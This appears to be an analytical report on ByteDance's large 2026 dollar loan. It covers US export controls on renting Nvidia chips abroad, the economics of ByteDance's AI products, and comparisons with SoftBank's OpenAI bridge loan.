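When ByteDance arranged its loan in September 2026, it needed a US export licence to buy Nvidia's most powerful chips for its own data centres abroad, but it could rent the same chips from another company. On 19 November the United States restricted renting too.

An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled item to a given buyer or country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides who gets one. It can also control chips that foreign factories make with American technology, even when one Asian company sells them to another.

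### Buying a chip and renting time on one

US export rules mainly control the movement of goods, software and technical knowledge. If Nvidia sells chips to a server maker, which sells the finished servers to an operator in Malaysia, BIS can require a licence for each shipment. An engineer in Beijing can then send a training job to those servers over the internet without any hardware crossing a border.

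BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity in this way was not subject to its rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Until November 2026, a data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent a Chinese company the use of chips that nobody could ship to it without a licence.

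In Malaysia, Aolani was to own the chips that ByteDance would use. If a ByteDance subsidiary had bought them instead, the seller would have needed a licence, even though ByteDance's engineers would have run the same programs on the same machines.

### The rules up to May 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first required licences for Chinese companies' chip purchases outside China on 17 November 2023. BIS said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it aimed to limit China's access to technology that could modernise its military. The requirement covers any buyer whose own or ultimate parent's headquarters are in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. ByteDance's headquarters are in Beijing, so it cannot avoid the requirement by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore.

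On 15 January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on some sales to China. It had previously presumed that it would refuse a licence. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it considers applications case by case if the chip has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles:

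TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each operation

Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion and has a TPP of 36,000, so it doesn't qualify.

The exporter must also certify that American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders, and that it will ship no more than half as many of the chips to China and Macau as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave. The exporter must list any remote users from China and certain other countries, so BIS was already considering rented access to chips in this one case.

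The relaxation applies only to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes that it will refuse licences for Chinese companies' sites elsewhere, so ByteDance has a better chance of getting H200s for sites in China than for sites abroad. But its dollar loan is reportedly for projects outside China.

By May 2026, some exporters doubted whether the 2023 licence requirement still covered the most powerful chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had made it part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule. A seller could therefore argue that it no longer needed a licence to supply those chips to a ByteDance subsidiary in Malaysia.

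BIS rejected that argument on 31 May, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It said the 2023 requirement had applied throughout. Beijing criticised the guidance, but lawyers regarded it as a clarification and not a new restriction, according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

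The guidance also let bona fide data-centre operators keep using the chips they had "until further notice", so renting was still possible when ByteDance approached the banks in June. But *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by 7 August BIS was examining how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. The release of the Chinese company Moonshot's model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice. Banks had until 19 August to place their orders for the loan, so they had nearly two weeks' public warning that the rules might tighten.

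### The November rule

BIS made the new rule public on 16 November, although its press release is dated 15 November. The rule took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027, and BIS may still revise it.

The rule requires a licence to ship or transfer an advanced chip anywhere in the world if the sender knows the chip will go into a data centre supplying "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or the other listed countries. It does not ban renting itself. The threshold for "significant" is a combined TPP of 12,000,000, according to another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

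That threshold is low for a company of ByteDance's size. It equals about 333 B200 chips, or fewer than five of the 72-chip racks planned for Malaysia. At the reported Malaysian price, those chips would cost about $23 million, less than 0.1% of the loan. The full Malaysian cluster would be about 108 times the threshold, and the 2,304 chips at Nscale's site in Norway are nearly seven times the threshold.

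BIS counts linked data centres together if they share resources and work as a unit, so an operator can't avoid the rule simply by spreading ByteDance's work over several small sites. The rule also applies if an operator imports chips for other customers and later gives a Chinese company access above the threshold. It still covers American chips built into a foreign-made server, because BIS has removed the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content.

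The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS cited the risk that buyers there would divert chips. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Aolani is Singaporean, so it presumably needs a licence for new chips in Malaysia even if it finds customers with no connection to China. Norway, Iceland, Finland and the Philippines are not on the list, so whether shipments there need a licence depends mainly on who will use the chips.

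The American exemption would probably not help ByteDance much. According to Morrison Foerster, it exempts companies from the five-country requirement but not from the controls on Chinese use. If an American company ran the Malaysian data centre and rented thousands of B200s to ByteDance, the American company's supplier would apparently still need a licence.

The rule also contains a "commercial recommender exception". Judging by its name, this may cover systems that choose videos or products for users, as TikTok's algorithm does. A broad exception could protect much of TikTok's computing abroad, though probably not the training of a general AI model such as Doubao.

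| In force from | Measure | ByteDance buys chips for a site abroad | ByteDance rents chips abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 | Licences for companies headquartered in China | Seller needs a licence | No licence needed |
| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 sales to China | Refusal still presumed | No change |
| 31 May 2026 | Guidance on foreign subsidiaries | Licence requirement confirmed | Operators may keep using their chips |
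| 19 November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Seller still needs a licence | New chips need a licence above the threshold |

The rule formally loosens controls for many other buyers by repealing most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including limits on computing power in more than 120 countries. BIS had not been enforcing those limits, and their repeal does little for a company headquartered in Beijing. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, calls the repeal a major act of deregulation that favours American companies over foreign rivals.

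The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let BIS directly control the remote use of chips as well as their shipment. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law by early December. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. BIS probably tied the November rule to the movement of chips because its power over remote use is uncertain.

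### The controversy at Nvidia

The rule came out during a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In early November, leaks revealed his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that American officials were investigating for supplying computing power to Chinese customers. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. Some leaks described the executive as a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, but Elon Musk and David Sacks, technology advisers to President Trump, have cast doubt on that claim. Huang resigned at the board's request.

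Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its existence, since BIS had been studying remote access since at least August. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* also suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

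The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, not BIS itself, with writing the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen this before, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. This makes licensing harder for ByteDance and its suppliers to predict, because BIS's past decisions may be a poor guide to what the Treasury and the White House want.

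On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to organisations on the list. Rhodium's account does not connect these companies to ByteDance. But the additions show that an operator can lose its supply of American chips because of its customers, a risk ByteDance's suppliers now have to consider.

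### Chips in use, on order and still to be ordered

Operators that already supplied significant computing to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". These would affect later shipments, so Aolani, which plans a large expansion, could lose far more by keeping ByteDance as a customer without a licence than an operator that does not intend to grow.

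Operators could also face trouble over earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster note that the rule contains "contestable" assertions about the legal status of those centres. The May guidance may be relevant because it requires a licence when chips are "for" a company headquartered in China. BIS could argue that a cluster built for a single Chinese customer met that description from the start, even though another company owned it.

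If ByteDance lost chips it already uses, it would pay less rent but be short of computing power. The known payments are small compared with the loan. The harder problem would be moving work from a site like the Malaysian cluster to other machines, perhaps within three months.

The rule gives less protection to chips that ByteDance's suppliers have ordered but not received. It protects some goods already in transit, but only for 30 days, until 19 December, and it doesn't cover orders still in a warehouse. Nvidia has told partners including Dell and Supermicro that it will pause server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, a senior industry insider told Yicai Global on 28 November.

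The report of a pause comes from one unnamed person, although a pause would make sense while Nvidia works out which customers need licences. It would delay ByteDance's spending but not necessarily end it. A pause in other companies' orders would also matter to ByteDance, because operators buy most of the chips it is known to rent. If those chips arrive late, ByteDance will get the computing late too, and it can put off drawing the loan, usually for a small fee.

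ByteDance probably hasn't yet ordered most of the computing that $29.6 billion could pay for, and the rules matter most for those future orders. TikTok's planned investment in Thailand is the clearest example. ByteDance already needed a licence to put its own advanced Nvidia chips there, and BIS presumed that it would refuse. The November rule therefore made it harder for ByteDance to rent the chips from a neighbouring data centre instead, but didn't take away a right to buy them.

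The Thai project could still go ahead with ordinary servers, which the controls on AI chips do not cover. ByteDance could also look for computing inside the United States. A chip in a Texas data centre has not been exported, so the November rule does not seem to apply to it. Other American restrictions might, however, and a large Chinese customer would attract political attention.

In one scenario in Rhodium's analysis, Chinese companies would rent chips abroad through large American cloud companies. ByteDance could then use the loan to rent American computing power, but Washington could change the terms.

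The rule may also make it harder for ByteDance's suppliers to borrow. Yicai Global links the delayed loan extension for the operator in Malaysia to the new restrictions. This is plausible because a lender that relied on rent from Chinese customers would want to know whether the operator could lawfully keep serving them.

### Chinese limits and alternatives to Nvidia

ByteDance can't freely use Nvidia chips in China. In November 2025 The Information reported that Chinese regulators had barred the company from using them in new data centres in the country. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Beijing had allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy some H200s, apparently as an exception. Such purchases need approval from both the American and Chinese governments, and either can withdraw it.

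ByteDance can replace Nvidia's chips more easily for inference, which is running a trained model, than for training. To train a large model, thousands of chips must exchange results constantly, and a slow connection or a software fault can hold up all of them. Engineers have also written much of their training software for Nvidia's chips. In inference, a small group of chips can answer one user's question without waiting for the rest of the data centre, so a company can add slower chips as demand grows if it can afford the extra electricity.

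Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai chip designer, sells separate product lines for training and inference. Baidu announced the M100, an inference chip planned for 2026, and the M300, planned for 2027, which handles both training and inference. Both companies could more realistically supply ByteDance with chips for inference than for training its largest models. Chen Jingwei, the data-centre specialist Yicai interviewed, expects some Southeast Asian operators to adopt Chinese chips but says the chips still need time to mature.

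Qualcomm, an American company, designed its AI200 and AI250 chips for inference, so they are not a substitute for Nvidia's in training. BIS classifies chips by performance, not brand, so ByteDance faces the same licence requirements if a Qualcomm chip exceeds the limits. The January BIS rule, for example, mentions an AMD chip alongside Nvidia's H200.

Designing its own chips would reduce ByteDance's dependence on suppliers, but it would need a manufacturer to make them. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the company was developing an inference chip, was discussing production with Samsung and hoped to make at least 100,000 that year. ByteDance said information about the project was inaccurate. If each chip did a third of the work of a B200, 100,000 of them would do slightly less work than the planned Malaysian cluster.

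The November rule adds an obstacle to that plan. BIS already told foreign factories to presume that certain advanced chips were controlled AI chips for data centres unless they could show otherwise. It now gives factories fewer ways to rebut that presumption when it has not approved or authorised the chip's designer, depending on where the designer or its parent company is headquartered. A factory in South Korea or Taiwan may therefore need a licence to accept ByteDance's order.

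Switching to Chinese chips would also make the dollar loan less useful to ByteDance. Chinese suppliers can take payment in yuan, and their products are easiest to install in China. The insider who spoke to Yicai expects Chinese internet companies to keep building at home with Chinese servers in 2027, even if they progress more slowly and earn less. ByteDance could pay for that from its Chinese profits, without borrowing dollars. The loan's terms do not tie it to AI, so ByteDance could still use it for purposes other than those Reuters' sources described.

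### The case for and against the controls

Supporters of the November rule say that renting chips abroad defeated the purpose of the earlier controls. They argue that keeping chips out of China achieves little if a company can train a model in Malaysia and send it to Beijing as a file. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule for closing a loophole that he said China had exploited for years. ByteDance's reported use of Aolani supports this argument, since a cloud contract gave the company access to chips it could not buy without a licence.

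According to Rhodium, some supporters also believe that the United States has only a short time to use its lead. They expect AI systems to become able to build their own successors, which could give the leading country a decisive advantage. Anthropic, the American AI company, shares this view. It also wants limits on the speed of AI development, which the United States could safely accept only if China slowed down too.

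China's commerce ministry objects that Washington has stretched the idea of national security and interfered in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. The ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the announcement, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The objection about trade with other countries has some force, because the rule can stop a British operator from serving a Chinese customer in Norway. The United States answers that the chips depend on American technology. Beijing also restricts the same chips at home, so its complaint is less about free trade than it sounds.

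The rule's timing added to the dispute. The Trump administration issued it just as the president left for talks with Xi Jinping, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026).

Huang argued that tighter controls would push China to make its own chips sooner, and that the United States would lose the chance to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. Nvidia had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Rhodium's estimates offer a way to test the argument on its merits. They compare the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies, at home or abroad. The table shows how many times larger the American total would be in 2030.

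| American policy | China struggles to expand chip production | China expands it successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Renting through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls on renting, smuggling and H200 sales | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls produce a larger American lead in both columns. But if they also caused China's chip production to succeed when it would otherwise have struggled, the lead would be fivefold under either policy, and the strict controls would have gained nothing by 2030. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much American policy affects Chinese production. Beijing was already pushing companies towards Chinese chips before November 2026, which suggests that looser controls would not have stopped the effort. They might still have slowed it by giving companies like ByteDance less reason to put up with weaker chips.

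The short-term effect of strict enforcement is less doubtful. Rhodium estimates that it would double the American lead in 2027, from six times to 12 times. This would happen within the first 16 months of ByteDance's three-year loan, before Baidu's newer chips or ByteDance's own designs could replace much of the lost computing. Rhodium thinks a mix of the two policies is more likely, because Trump's advisers disagree and the administration worries about Chinese retaliation.

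## The AI products that the computing serves

ByteDance's research team, Seed, trains AI models, which the company's apps and cloud service run for users. Doubao is the name of both a chatbot and the family of models behind it. Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, sells other companies access to the Doubao models, the video generator Seedance and the image generator Seedream. Douyin and TikTok use their own AI models to choose videos and advertisements for each user.

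### Users, tokens and prices

The Doubao chatbot had 419 million monthly users in September 2026, the most of any AI app in China, according to QuestMobile figures in *豆包死磕“10万亿”*, a commentary on the Chinese technology site TMTPost. It has more than 200 million daily users, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026).

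The number of tokens has grown much faster than the number of users.

| Month | Tokens a day |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 16.4 trillion |
| October 2025 | More than 30 trillion |
| March 2026 | 120 trillion |
| June 2026 | More than 180 trillion |

The October figure is a Goldman Sachs estimate in City AM's *TikTok owner eyes $23bn AI spend amid Nvidia chip uncertainty* (2025). Tan Dai, the president of Volcano Engine, announced the June figure and said he saw no sign of growth slowing, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). But in *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型，张一鸣：不蒸馏、别被Coding这种短期热点影响*, for the Chinese business outlet LatePost, 陈 and 高 (2026) reported that ByteDance had planned for 250 trillion to 300 trillion. They attribute the shortfall to slower growth at Seedance, after demand from makers of short online dramas levelled off. Usage still rose by half in three months.

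China as a whole used more than 500 trillion tokens a day in June, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). ByteDance's share would be about a third if both figures count tokens the same way.

Volcano Engine charges 6 yuan ($0.89) per million tokens read by its main language model, Doubao 2.1 Pro, and 30 yuan ($4.47) per million tokens written. Rereading text that the model has recently processed costs 1.2 yuan per million tokens. Programming assistants reread the same files many times, so their average price is about 1.96 yuan per million tokens, according to 张 in *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线*. The video model Seedance 2.0 cost 46 yuan per million tokens in March, or about 1 yuan per second of video, according to *豆包大模型*, a headline list on the Chinese news site DoNews.

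ByteDance probably receives no direct payment for most of the 180 trillion tokens. Volcano Engine handled 49.5% of the 1,944 trillion tokens that customers used on China's public clouds in 2025, or about 2.6 trillion a day. ByteDance's models were already handling 16.4 trillion a day that May, so its own apps presumably used most of the rest.

This also casts doubt on what people close to Volcano Engine told LatePost, that Seedance and Seedream use more than half of all the tokens. At Seedance's March price, half of 180 trillion tokens a day would cost customers more than $200 billion a year, which is close to ByteDance's entire revenue. Either ByteDance gives most of this use away, it charges much less than that price, or the sources meant only the tokens that Volcano Engine sells.

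### How the models compare with their rivals

When ByteDance launched Doubao 2.1 Pro in June, it published scores level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on Terminal Bench, which tests whether a model can complete engineering tasks by typing commands. The model came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on SWE-Pro, which tests longer software projects. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

Independent evidence is less favorable to ByteDance's language models. 陈 and 高 report that several outside evaluations placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 close to the best foreign closed models, but they mention no such result for Seed. They also report that the market response to Seed's previous language model, in February, was limited.

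*字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) reports that on 3 December Zhu Wenjia, a senior manager at ByteDance's Seed, acknowledged a clear gap with OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies rarely understate their own products, so his admission is probably a better guide to its models' quality than the launch scores. ByteDance planned to release Doubao 2.2 in August but had not done so by early December. Meanwhile, it opened its office product, Doubao Work, to models from Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek.

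Video is ByteDance's strongest field. Seedance 2.0 quickly gained a reputation as the best video model in the world after its launch in February, according to 陈 and 高. An analyst at the research firm Omdia sees ByteDance as competing with Chinese companies on data centres and with global ones on models that handle text, images and video. The global comparison fits video better than text. The data centre comparison is easier to support, since Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent more than $300 billion in 2025, about ten times what ByteDance planned in May to spend in 2026.

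### The ten-trillion-parameter model

On 6 August LatePost reported that ByteDance was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, though the plan was at an early stage and might never lead to a release. The next day the Financial Times reported that ByteDance was already training a model with "as many as 10 trillion parameters", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale* (2026). One of the newspaper's sources said the first stage of training would take three to six months and ByteDance would settle the final size later, according to 智东西's *曝字节训10亿参数大模型，或超Mythos 5，张一鸣、梁汝波先后发声* (2026).

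The Next Web presented the ten-trillion model as fact in September, but ByteDance has not confirmed it. Zhu said only that Seed's next model would be significantly larger. ByteDance is very likely preparing a model larger than its current ones, and ten trillion is best read as the top of the possible range.

A rough calculation shows how much of the loan such a model might need. The number of operations needed to train a language model is approximately:

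operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Many large models use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token. If a model had ten trillion parameters, with a tenth of them active, and were trained on 100 trillion tokens, training would take about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. The 36,000 B200 chips planned for Malaysia, running at 40% of their rated 8-bit speed, would finish in about 107 days. This is within the reported three to six months, although different assumptions could easily double or halve the estimate.

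Those chips would cost about $2.5 billion, less than a tenth of the loan. Experiments and failed runs also need computing, but developing a single model would not explain a loan of this size.

Preparing the training data could be another large expense. Zhu cited industry estimates that the leading American laboratories train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, at least half of them synthetic, or written by other models. Producing 100 trillion usable tokens may require generating 1,000 trillion, because much of the output is not good enough, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts* (2026). Generating that many would cost 30 billion yuan, or about $4.5 billion, at Doubao 2.1 Pro's list price for written text. ByteDance would pay less to use its own model, but preparing the data could still require a great deal of inference.

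Seed could save money through distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Zhu said that ByteDance had considered and rejected this. Distilled data can improve a model within months, but the team then has trouble telling whether its own training methods are working. He acknowledged that falling behind could seriously hurt ByteDance.

### Which products earn money

ByteDance's AI business had annualised revenue of about $4 billion in July, according to Caixin's *字节跳动调整AI业务架构 大模型业务ARR为40亿美元* (2026). An annualised figure is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so ByteDance may not have earned $4 billion in any one year. The $4 billion is the most that any Chinese company has publicly claimed, according to Stanciuc's *ByteDance tops China’s AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao* (2026). It is unclear exactly what the figure covers. Caixin describes it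 as revenue from large models, while EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) includes cloud computing and related businesses.

$4 billion a year spread over 180 trillion tokens a day is about 0.4 yuan per million tokens, roughly a fifth of Volcano Engine's average price for programming work. This is further evidence that ByteDance earns nothing directly from most of the tokens its models process.

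Seedance may provide nearly half of the AI revenue. By June it was earning more than 1 billion yuan a month, or about $1.8 billion a year, according to one unnamed source cited in *字节跳动 Seedance 2.0 视频生成模型月营收已超 10 亿元，仍在爬升期* (钟, 2026). Its customers include ByteDance's rival Tencent.

The chatbot, by contrast, took in less than 1 million yuan a day in the first half of 2026, mostly from shopping commissions, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026). LatePost estimated from public prices and typical profit margins that running the app cost tens of millions of yuan a day in May. At 30 million yuan a day, for example, that would be about $1.6 billion a year, against revenue of less than $55 million. ByteDance is trying to close the gap by letting people shop inside the chatbot.

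ByteDance also hopes to earn more from workplace AI. It launched Doubao Work in August, as Chinese internet companies turned to this market after spending billions of yuan to attract consumers, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* (2026). By 18 November the product had more than 8 million daily users and annualised revenue above 2 billion yuan (about $300 million). TMTPost notes that the product benefited from Lark's existing business customers, so not all of that revenue is new.

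AI can also raise advertising income, which ByteDance would not normally count as AI revenue. In a typical online auction, an app ranks advertisements by the advertiser's bid multiplied by the chance that the user will click. Suppose an advertiser pays 1 yuan a click and 20 of every 1,000 viewers click. If a better model chooses viewers more accurately and 21 click, the app earns 5% more from the same number of views. A better recommendation system may also keep people watching longer, which leaves room for more advertisements.

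At the pace of the first half of 2026, ByteDance's revenue is about $240 billion a year, so an improvement that raised it by 1% would bring in $2.4 billion, more than half of the company's annualised AI revenue. But ByteDance has not published how much newer AI models add to its advertising income. Group profit slipped in the first half of 2026 despite higher revenue, so any such gain had not yet outweighed the company's rising costs.

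Better models could also save ByteDance money. The company has been paying more than $1 billion a year to use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, according to The Next Web. Replacing OpenAI's models with its own would save the equivalent of up to about 70% of the loan's yearly interest, before the cost of running the replacements.

### What the computing would have to earn

Suppose ByteDance spends the whole $29.6 billion on chips and related hardware that will be worth nothing after a fixed number of years. To break even, it must earn enough each year to cover:

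yearly cost = interest + hardware cost ÷ years of use

Interest is about $1.4 billion a year at the early December rate. Depreciation already accounts for the hardware's purchase price, so loan repayments are not counted as a further cost. The last column of the table assumes that 30 cents of every dollar of new revenue goes on electricity, staff and other running costs.

| Years of use | Wear per year | Wear plus interest | New revenue needed per year |
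|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $9.9 billion | $11.3 billion | $16.1 billion |
| 5 | $5.9 billion | $7.3 billion | $10.5 billion |
| 6 | $4.9 billion | $6.3 billion | $9.1 billion |

If the chips were used for five years, ByteDance would need $10.5 billion of new revenue a year, more than two and a half times its July rate of AI revenue. It could instead raise its total revenue by about 4% through better recommendations and advertising, if the running costs were similar. The yearly cost would be lower if part of the loan paid for buildings, which last longer than chips.

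Volcano Engine's growth makes the target look difficult but possible. Its revenue was about 15 billion yuan in 2025, and it aims for more than 40 billion in 2026, an increase of roughly $3.7 billion. Three more increases of that size would be enough to reach the target, but the new revenue would also have to pay for the computing that ByteDance is buying with its own cash. The Chinese market is also still small. EconoTimes puts the combined AI revenue of six Chinese companies, including ByteDance, at $11 billion a year, compared with $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic.

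Zhao Qi, who runs Doubao, told staff in August that he was not worried about the financial return because the market was so large, but that revenue still mattered. Seedance supports his optimism, since customers paid for it soon after it took the lead among video models. But ByteDance has no comparable lead in language models, and much of its planned training spending is meant to gain one. A person close to Seed told LatePost that the plan for a much larger model was "like a gamble".

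### Which products need computing outside China

| Product | Who pays | Reason to compute outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao chatbot | Almost nobody yet | Weak, because its users are mainly in China |
| Doubao Work | Companies | Weak for the same reason |
| Seedance | Cloud customers and app users | Strong, because half of its revenue comes from abroad |
| TikTok recommendations and advertising | Advertisers and sellers | Strong, because all of its users are abroad |
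| Training of language models | Nobody directly | Access to Nvidia chips |

Seedance has the best-documented foreign demand of the newer AI products. Its overseas revenue grew nearly fivefold in six months, according to a person close to Volcano Engine cited in TechNode's *Overseas markets reportedly account for half of Seedance revenue* (2026). ByteDance could generate foreign customers' videos in China, since a short delay matters little when a clip takes minutes to produce, but it has better access to advanced chips abroad. TikTok needs servers near its users more than Seedance does, because it must choose the next video almost instantly and some governments want their citizens' data stored nearby.

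Training is not tied to foreign users in this way. By November 2025 ByteDance was developing its newest language models in Southeast Asian data centres to gain access to Nvidia chips, according to a Financial Times report cited in IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia* (2025). ByteDance would have less reason to train there if Chinese chips became good enough. Seed has already completed the main training stage of one model, Seed-OSS, on Chinese chips, and Zhu said Seed would use them for larger models.

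If ByteDance moved training back to China, it would have to justify most of its computing abroad by the needs of TikTok and Seedance. In June, Seedance's revenue was running at 1 billion yuan a month, half of it from overseas. At that rate, overseas revenue would be about $900 million a year, which before running costs would cover less than two-thirds of the annual interest on the loan. Seedance has probably grown since then.

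## How the loan compares with other borrowing for AI

The closest comparison in size is a $40 billion loan that SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, arranged in March 2026 to buy more of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Neither SoftBank nor ByteDance pledged collateral. But SoftBank had only a year to repay and planned to do so with existing assets and newly raised funds, while ByteDance has at least three years and large profits from its apps.

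### SoftBank's bridge loan

In February 2026 SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI, in three $10 billion instalments due by 1 April, 1 July and 1 October. On 27 March it agreed to borrow up to $40 billion, mainly to pay for these instalments, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). This was a bridge loan, a short loan that the borrower expects to replace with longer-lasting funding. It came from JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the Japanese banks Mizuho, SMBC and MUFG, and was due on 25 March 2027.

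Five banks underwrote SoftBank's $40 billion loan, so SoftBank could count on the money before any other bank had agreed to join. Split evenly, each bank's share was $8 billion. The five then asked other banks to take on about $5 billion each, according to 9fin. ByteDance's banks committed about $1 billion each on average.

SoftBank Group drew $30 billion and had repaid $4.1 billion of it by early September. It then announced in *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026) that it would repay the remaining $25.9 billion on 15 September, six months early.

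SoftBank did not name the source of that money, but it had been borrowing heavily elsewhere. It sold bonds in April partly to repay the bridge loan, according to Newswav's *SoftBank raises $1.5 billion, 1.75 billion euros with bond sale*. In early September it borrowed $11.87 billion for two years from around 20 banks, and it had also taken a $10 billion loan backed by its OpenAI shares, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). Later that month it sold $11.1 billion of bonds, mostly to pay for the last OpenAI instalment, according to Morrison Foerster's *MoFo Advises SoftBank on its Record US$11.1 Billion Bond Offering* (2026). The two loans and the September bonds add up to about $33 billion, more than SoftBank ever drew from the bridge loan, so it seems to have replaced short-term debt with longer-term debt without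 reducing what it owes.

### Where the loan ranks

Reuters and The Next Web both called ByteDance's loan the second-largest in Asia in 2026. The bulletin *字节跳动据报获近300亿美元贷款 为亚洲今年第二大* (2026), from the Chinese financial portal 金融界, limits the claim to dollar loans and says only SoftBank's bridge loan was larger.

The narrower claim is safer because Chinese banks can lend very large amounts in yuan. In 2018, the state-owned carmaker FAW got a credit line of 1 trillion yuan, or about $145 billion, from 16 Chinese banks, according to IFR's *SoftBank lines up mammoth loan for OpenAI deal* (2026). A yuan loan a quarter of that size would be larger than ByteDance's but would not appear in a ranking of dollar loans.

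As of early December, no later loan appears to have changed the ranking by size. SoftBank's $11.87 billion loan is much smaller than ByteDance's, and SoftBank's September bonds are not a loan. *Tencent, State Grid and ASUS tap debt markets* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese computer maker ASUS borrowed $2 billion from banks through its Singapore subsidiary.

ByteDance's loan ranks second to SoftBank's bridge loan, which allowed SoftBank to draw up to $40 billion. SoftBank drew $30 billion, only $400 million more than ByteDance's loan. Since the bridge loan lasted less than a year, ByteDance's loan is probably the largest dollar loan in Asia in 2026 with a term of more than one year.

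Over a longer period, the loan ranks no higher than fifth in the Asia-Pacific region. Besides the FAW and SoftBank loans, IFR lists a loan of 4.3 trillion yen (then $40.7 billion) to the telecoms company NTT in 2020 and one of $30.85 billion to the drugmaker Takeda in 2018. The NTT, Takeda and SoftBank loans were bridge loans to buy companies or shares, and FAW's credit line was part of a government plan to revive north-eastern China. ByteDance's loan, by contrast, is ordinary corporate borrowing for several years.

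### Terms and price

| | ByteDance loan | SoftBank bridge loan | SoftBank bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2026 | March 2026 | April and September 2026 |
| Amount | $29.6 billion | Up to $40 billion | $11.5 billion and €2.75 billion |
| Lenders | Nearly 30 banks | Five banks at first | Bond investors |
| Security | None | None | None |
| Price | SOFR plus 0.68 points, about 4.3% in early September | Tied to SoftBank's credit rating | 7.625% to 8.5% on the April dollar bonds |
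| Due | After three years, or up to five | After 364 days | After 3.5 to 7.5 years for the September bonds |
| Main source of repayment | Profits from apps, or a new loan | Existing assets and new funding | Existing assets and new funding |

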